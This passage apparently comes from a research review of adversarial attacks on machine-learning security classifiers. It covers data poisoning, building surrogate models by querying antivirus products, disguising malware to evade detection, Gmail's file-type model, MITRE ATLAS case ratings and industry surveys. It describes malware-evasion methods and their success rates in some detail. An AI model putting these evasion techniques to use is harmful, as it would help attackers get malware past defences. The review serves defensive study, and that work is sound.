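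The filters did better on two other systems, but they also reduced the classifiers' performance. For the system that predicts which flaws criminals will exploit, the targeted version of RONI corrected 40 per cent of the attacks but left the classifier with only 67 per cent of its original performance. For a system that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach, micromodels corrected 55 per cent of the attacks and preserved 91 per cent of the performance. Micromodels suited this system because many of its features track events over time.

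The attacker had perfect knowledge in all of these tests, so they don't show how well filters work against someone who relies on a surrogate. Such an attacker might misjudge how much the poison will harm the detector's overall performance and get caught. In the Android experiments, the attacker both overestimated and underestimated this harm. With 8,514 independent apps, the attacker expected the detector to keep 93 per cent of its performance after a successful attack, but it kept 99 per cent. The attacker also greatly overestimated the chance of success with this small surrogate. With 43,865 independent apps, the attacker expected performance to rise to 104 per cent of the original, but it fell to 99 per cent. The real loss was about 1 per cent in both cases, which a defender might not notice.

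## Deployed systems, incident records and surveys

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained the target themselves and decided how much the attacker would know about it. An attacker facing a commercial detector usually knows very little about its training data, but may be able to submit files and use the detector's outputs to label a surrogate dataset, or may find an easier method that needs no surrogate.

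### Generating data from the target's answers

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker could start with almost no data. The target was a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained neural networks for its customers. The researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, had the classifier label them, and trained a surrogate on the labels. They then made a copy of each image, altered slightly in the direction to which the surrogate's output was most sensitive, and had the classifier label the copies. Each round doubled the dataset, so after six rounds they had 6,400 images.

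The surrogate got only 67 per cent of test digits right, but 79 per cent of the altered digits made using it fooled MetaMind's classifier. Starting with 150 digits from the same collection as the target's training data raised the surrogate's accuracy to 81 per cent and the attack's success rate to 84 per cent. Better-matched data improved the surrogate much more than it improved the attack. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same generous limit Richards and colleagues used. Suciu and colleagues later reported a success rate of about 18 per cent for digits, even when the attacker had most of the target's training images.

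Similar attacks succeeded 96 per cent of the time against a model hosted on Amazon's service and 89 per cent of the time against one on Google's. The services were real, but the researchers had created all three models through their own accounts, so they did not have to get past a detector that a company had built to stop attackers.

The method also suits images better than programs, which may stop working when altered. An attacker who wants to query a malware detector therefore still needs real files, from honeypots or elsewhere.

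### Copying antivirus products

In *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, Rigaki and Garcia (2022) used real Windows files to query three public models, one trained on EMBER's 2018 edition and two on SOREL-20M, and four unnamed commercial antivirus products. The targets returned only the label "malicious" or "harmless". Rigaki and Garcia trained a surrogate on some of these labels, queried the target with new files for which the surrogate's predictions were uncertain, and repeated the process.

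Agreement is the share of test files to which the surrogate and the target gave the same answer. The best surrogates agreed with the public models on 98 to 99 per cent of files, using up to 25,000 queries, which is about 4 per cent of the size of EMBER's training set. They agreed with the antivirus products on 97 to 99 per cent of files, using only 4,000 queries.

High agreement is easy to reach when the target is rarely wrong, because someone who ignored the target and gave every file its true label would agree with the target whenever the target was right. The last column of the table shows how much agreement this would have produced.

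| Target | Best surrogate's agreement | Agreement of the true labels |
|---|---|---|
| EMBER model | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| SOREL-20M decision trees | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| SOREL-20M neural network | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| Antivirus product 1 | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Antivirus product 2 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Antivirus product 3 | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Antivirus product 4 | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| SOREL-20M decision trees, on EMBER files | 96.3% | 91.2% |
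| SOREL-20M neural network, on EMBER files | 96.5% | 90.5% |

For three of the antivirus products, the true labels would have matched the target better than the best surrogate did. For the public models, the most successful type of surrogate had an advantage because it received each file's true label as an input.

In the last two rows, Rigaki and Garcia queried the SOREL-20M models with files from EMBER, fewer than 14 per cent of which also appear in SOREL-20M. They conclude that using data from a different source makes the surrogate match the target less well, because agreement fell from about 99 to 96 per cent. But these are also the only rows in which the surrogate clearly learned the target's mistakes. The targets got about 9 per cent of the EMBER files wrong, so their answers gave the attacker much more new information than in the other rows.

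A similar caution applies to *Best-Effort Adversarial Approximation of Black-Box Malware Classifiers* (Ali and Eshete, 2020), in which the surrogate used different features from the target and shared no training files with it. The surrogate was 91 per cent accurate, the target was 97.8 per cent accurate, and the two agreed on 90 per cent of files. Two detectors with those accuracies would agree on about 89 per cent of files even if their mistakes were unrelated.

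### What queries add, and what they cost

Independently collected data contributed more to the antivirus surrogates than extra queries did. The best surrogates combined the products' 4,000 responses with the features and true labels in EMBER. The attacker couldn't have submitted EMBER's samples to the products, because the dataset doesn't include the original files. Without EMBER, the same kind of network reached at most 79 to 83 per cent agreement, depending on the product. Raising the number of queries from 4,000 to about 140,000 changed the best surrogates' agreement by less than one percentage point.

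Rigaki and Garcia then used the surrogates to disguise malware. The more successful of two methods adds content from harmless programs to the malware. The table gives the products' detection rates for this method, with ranges covering four types of surrogate.

| Product | Original files, offline | Disguised files, offline | Original files, online | Disguised files, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 56–58% | 89% | 58–60% |
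| 2 | 100% | 97–99% | 100% | 98–99% |
| 3 | 77% | 47–49% | 99% | 82–83% |
| 4 | 82.5% | 76–78% | 99.9% | 99.7–99.9% |

Agreement between a surrogate and a product was a poor predictor of evasion. The surrogates matched product 2 best, yet almost none of the disguised files got past it. The attack on product 3 was also less successful than the results suggest, because when offline the product missed nearly a quarter of the files even before they were disguised.

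An attacker could have skipped the queries. The products detected about as many files when Rigaki and Garcia designed the disguises on the public EMBER and SOREL-20M models as when they used the surrogates. They expect the public models to become less useful as malware changes, which is plausible, but this experiment didn't test it. Their two methods used only the surrogates' outputs, not their gradients, so a stronger attack might have gained more from the queries.

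Designing a malware disguise directly against an antivirus product worked better than designing it against a surrogate, but it was slow. One run against product 4 had not finished after 24 hours. A surrogate can check thousands of files quickly, which would suit criminals who disguise malware for paying customers.

Whether a company notices the queries depends on where the detector runs. Rigaki and Garcia disconnected their antivirus products from the Internet to prevent updates during the experiments. An attacker with an installed copy could do the same, and the company would not see the queries. But the offline copy may behave differently from the one on a victim's computer. Products 3 and 4 detected far more malware when they could connect to the company's servers, but an attacker would have to let the company see the files to learn from those results.

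A company that answers queries on its own servers can log them, limit their number or reveal less in each answer. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces data from a catalogue of attacks on AI, lists all three as countermeasures. Papernot and colleagues also mention quotas, charges and the risk of detection. They reduced the number of queries by altering only a random selection of images in later rounds, so the dataset no longer doubled each round.

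An attacker who trains only on independent data avoids all of these measures, but can't tell how often the target disagrees with the true labels, and so can't judge whether querying it would be worth the risk.

### Gmail's public model

Sometimes an attacker needs neither queries nor a surrogate dataset. When Nasr and colleagues began their study of Magika, Gmail was using the same parameters as the version Google had published. With full access to the model, they could fool it in 90 per cent of cases by changing 13 bytes of a file while keeping the file usable. With Gmail's permission, they also sent a malicious PDF from one of their accounts to another. The attack worked only under certain conditions, because the file also had to avoid Gmail's other checks.

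Google then gave Gmail a separate, more robust model and kept its parameters secret. Nasr and colleagues estimate that a well-resourced attacker would have to change 50 bytes to fool this model 20 per cent of the time. Secrecy alone was not enough, because attacks designed on substitute models still transferred, but attackers had to train those substitutes first.

### Exercises and incidents in MITRE ATLAS

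MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry *Create Proxy AI Model* describes three ways to obtain what this literature calls a surrogate model. An attacker can train one on representative data, copy the target model by querying it, or use one that someone else has trained.

ATLAS also rates the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

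The July release of MITRE's catalogue *ATLAS* (2026) rates acquiring public AI artifacts as "realized", but that entry covers software and trained models as well as data. The narrower entry for datasets is rated only "demonstrated". PromptRiskDB gives the same rating to training a surrogate on such material. By MITRE's definitions, the dataset rating means that MITRE knew of exercises in which people collected datasets for an attack, but had not recorded a criminal doing so.

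The two cases closest to malware detection are both exercises by security companies. PromptRiskDB's *Evasion of Deep Learning Detector for Malware C&C Traffic* describes a test by Palo Alto Networks, whose researchers trained a model to recognise the traffic between malware and the servers that control it. They used a dataset similar to the one behind the company's own product, and their model performed similarly. Because they worked for the company, they could check how similar the datasets were, which an outsider could not.

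PromptRiskDB's *Confusing Antimalware Neural Networks* describes how Kaspersky researchers tested one of the company's own malware detectors. They concluded that an attacker who knows the detector's features doesn't need access to the model. AVID (2023), a database of weaknesses in AI systems, records that most of the altered malware evaded detection. Here too, employees may have known things about the system that would take an outsider a long time to discover.

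Much of MITRE's recent work concerns other kinds of attack. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 companies added more than 20 case studies and expanded coverage of language models and AI agents, which are programs that act with little supervision. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes incidents involving one such agent. An attacker who can mislead an agent with written instructions has little use for a collection of malware, so the ATLAS catalogue's growth in 2025 and 2026 is weak evidence about whether criminals train surrogates of malware detectors.

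### What practitioners say about access

A survey can reach companies that never publish their incidents. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, asking each about one of their projects. They recruited participants through social media, professional groups and personal contacts between April and July 2023, and 201 answered every question.

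About 72 per cent of respondents said outsiders had no access to their training data, 7 per cent said the data was public, and most of the rest didn't answer the question. These answers are compatible with the surrogate-dataset assumption, which is about attackers who can't see the training data. It would be more useful to know whether outsiders could collect similar data.

The most relevant survey question was about how much of the training data came from public sources. Among participants whose data was closed to outsiders, 47 per cent used no public data. At least 42 per cent used some, and 17 per cent took more than half of their data from public sources. An attacker could draw on the same sources to imitate the public part of the data. Companies with more experience of AI tended to use less public data, so the data of the best-defended companies may also be the hardest to imitate.

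Independent data might be useful to attackers because many participants restricted queries. More than a third allowed outsiders no queries, 16 per cent allowed fewer than 100, and another 16 per cent set no limit. At most 24 per cent would have allowed the 4,000 queries that Rigaki and Garcia sent to each antivirus product. About 7 per cent let outsiders submit data but not see the results, which rules out relabelling. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on how attacks transfer between models trained on different datasets, which most transfer experiments do not test because they split one dataset.

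Almost half of the participants fine-tuned models from outside their company, so an attacker who identified the original model might need much less data.

Grosse and colleagues also compared their results with published poisoning attacks. In 13 of the 16 papers they considered, the attacker altered 10 to 30 per cent of the training data, but few participants took that much of their data from public sources. Suciu and colleagues' attack on the Drebin detector is more realistic in this respect, since it added at most 0.5 per cent.

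Only 14 per cent of participants worked for cybersecurity companies, so the figures may not describe malware detectors well. Antivirus products are unusually easy to query because anyone can install one. Participants could also report only the kinds of access they knew about. Someone whose company collects malware with honeypots might say that outsiders have no access to the training data, without considering that outsiders supplied every sample in it.

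### Do attackers need anything this complicated?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore not prioritised defences against the attacks in research papers. In a 2023 talk about this work, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model).

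Researchers examined web pages from a security company's phishing detector, which looks for sites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks attackers have known for decades.

The sample left out pages the detector had confidently accepted. An attacker with a good surrogate would try to push a page well past the decision boundary, as Demontis and colleagues did in their experiments. Such a page would not have been among the 9,000. The study is good evidence that simple tricks still cause trouble for modern detectors, but it could easily have missed more sophisticated attacks.

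Apruzzese and colleagues' other examples concern how much effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The teams that came first and third used 320 and 608 queries and relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Rigaki and Garcia needed far more queries to build a surrogate of an antivirus product, although the tasks were different.

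They also describe Facebook's spam filter, which has several layers. The first ones are meant to stop attacks that depend on large numbers of queries. Spammers also don't get an immediate answer from the system. This would make relabelling difficult, so anyone who wanted a surrogate of the filter would have to rely mainly on independent data.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about systems that detect network intruders. It points out that outsiders can't easily query these systems, and that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical. But it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of real incidents, so it shouldn't count as a second search for them.

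The absence of gradients also doesn't rule out surrogates, because a criminal can try simple changes on a surrogate until one works. Rigaki and Garcia's attacks worked roughly this way.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy also doesn't establish how common such attackers are. Vassilev and colleagues list identically distributed data as a common assumption in "gray-box" attacks, but they are describing researchers' assumptions rather than the data criminals actually have.

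### Planning for capable attackers

Nasr and colleagues accept that fooling a model is rarely an attacker's easiest option, but they present Gmail as an exception. A few bytes were enough to send a file to the wrong scanner, while getting past the right one would have taken much more work. They recommend making the model hard enough to fool that it is no longer the weakest part of the system, without trying to make it impossible to fool.

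A more general reason to prepare is that surrogates become more attractive to attackers once a company blocks simpler methods. If old tricks still get past a detector, attackers don't need to train a surrogate, so the lack of known cases may partly reflect weak defences. Public datasets and models have also made surrogates easy to obtain.

Even so, a company whose detector misses decades-old tricks should fix that before paying for elaborate defences. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Attackers who rely on surrogate data have limited knowledge, so the two sides disagree less about what to do than the title of the Apruzzese paper suggests.

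### Attacks that leave no record

An incident database can include an attack only if someone notices it, works out how it was done and publishes the result. When evasion succeeds, the detector raises no alarm, so the attack may never be noticed. Even if an investigator finds the malware later, they can rarely tell from the file whether its author tested it on a surrogate, guessed, or paid someone else to disguise it. Any surrogate would have been trained on the attacker's own computers, and a honeypot that collects malware for a criminal looks the same from outside as one that collects it for a company.

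If each successful attack of this kind had a 1 per cent chance of reaching a public database with its method correctly identified, 50 attacks would have a 61 per cent chance of leaving no record (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61), and 500 attacks would have less than a 1 per cent chance. If the chance of being recorded were only 0.1 per cent, 500 attacks would leave no record about 61 per cent of the time. The empty record therefore makes widespread use unlikely only if investigators identify a reasonable share of cases, and nobody has measured that share.

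Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they were to notice an attack, but couldn't use the answers, which were spread around the middle of the scale as if people had been guessing. At the end of their talk, Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." Better evidence would probably have to come from attackers, for example from their seized computers or leaked messages, because they would hold any surrogate dataset.
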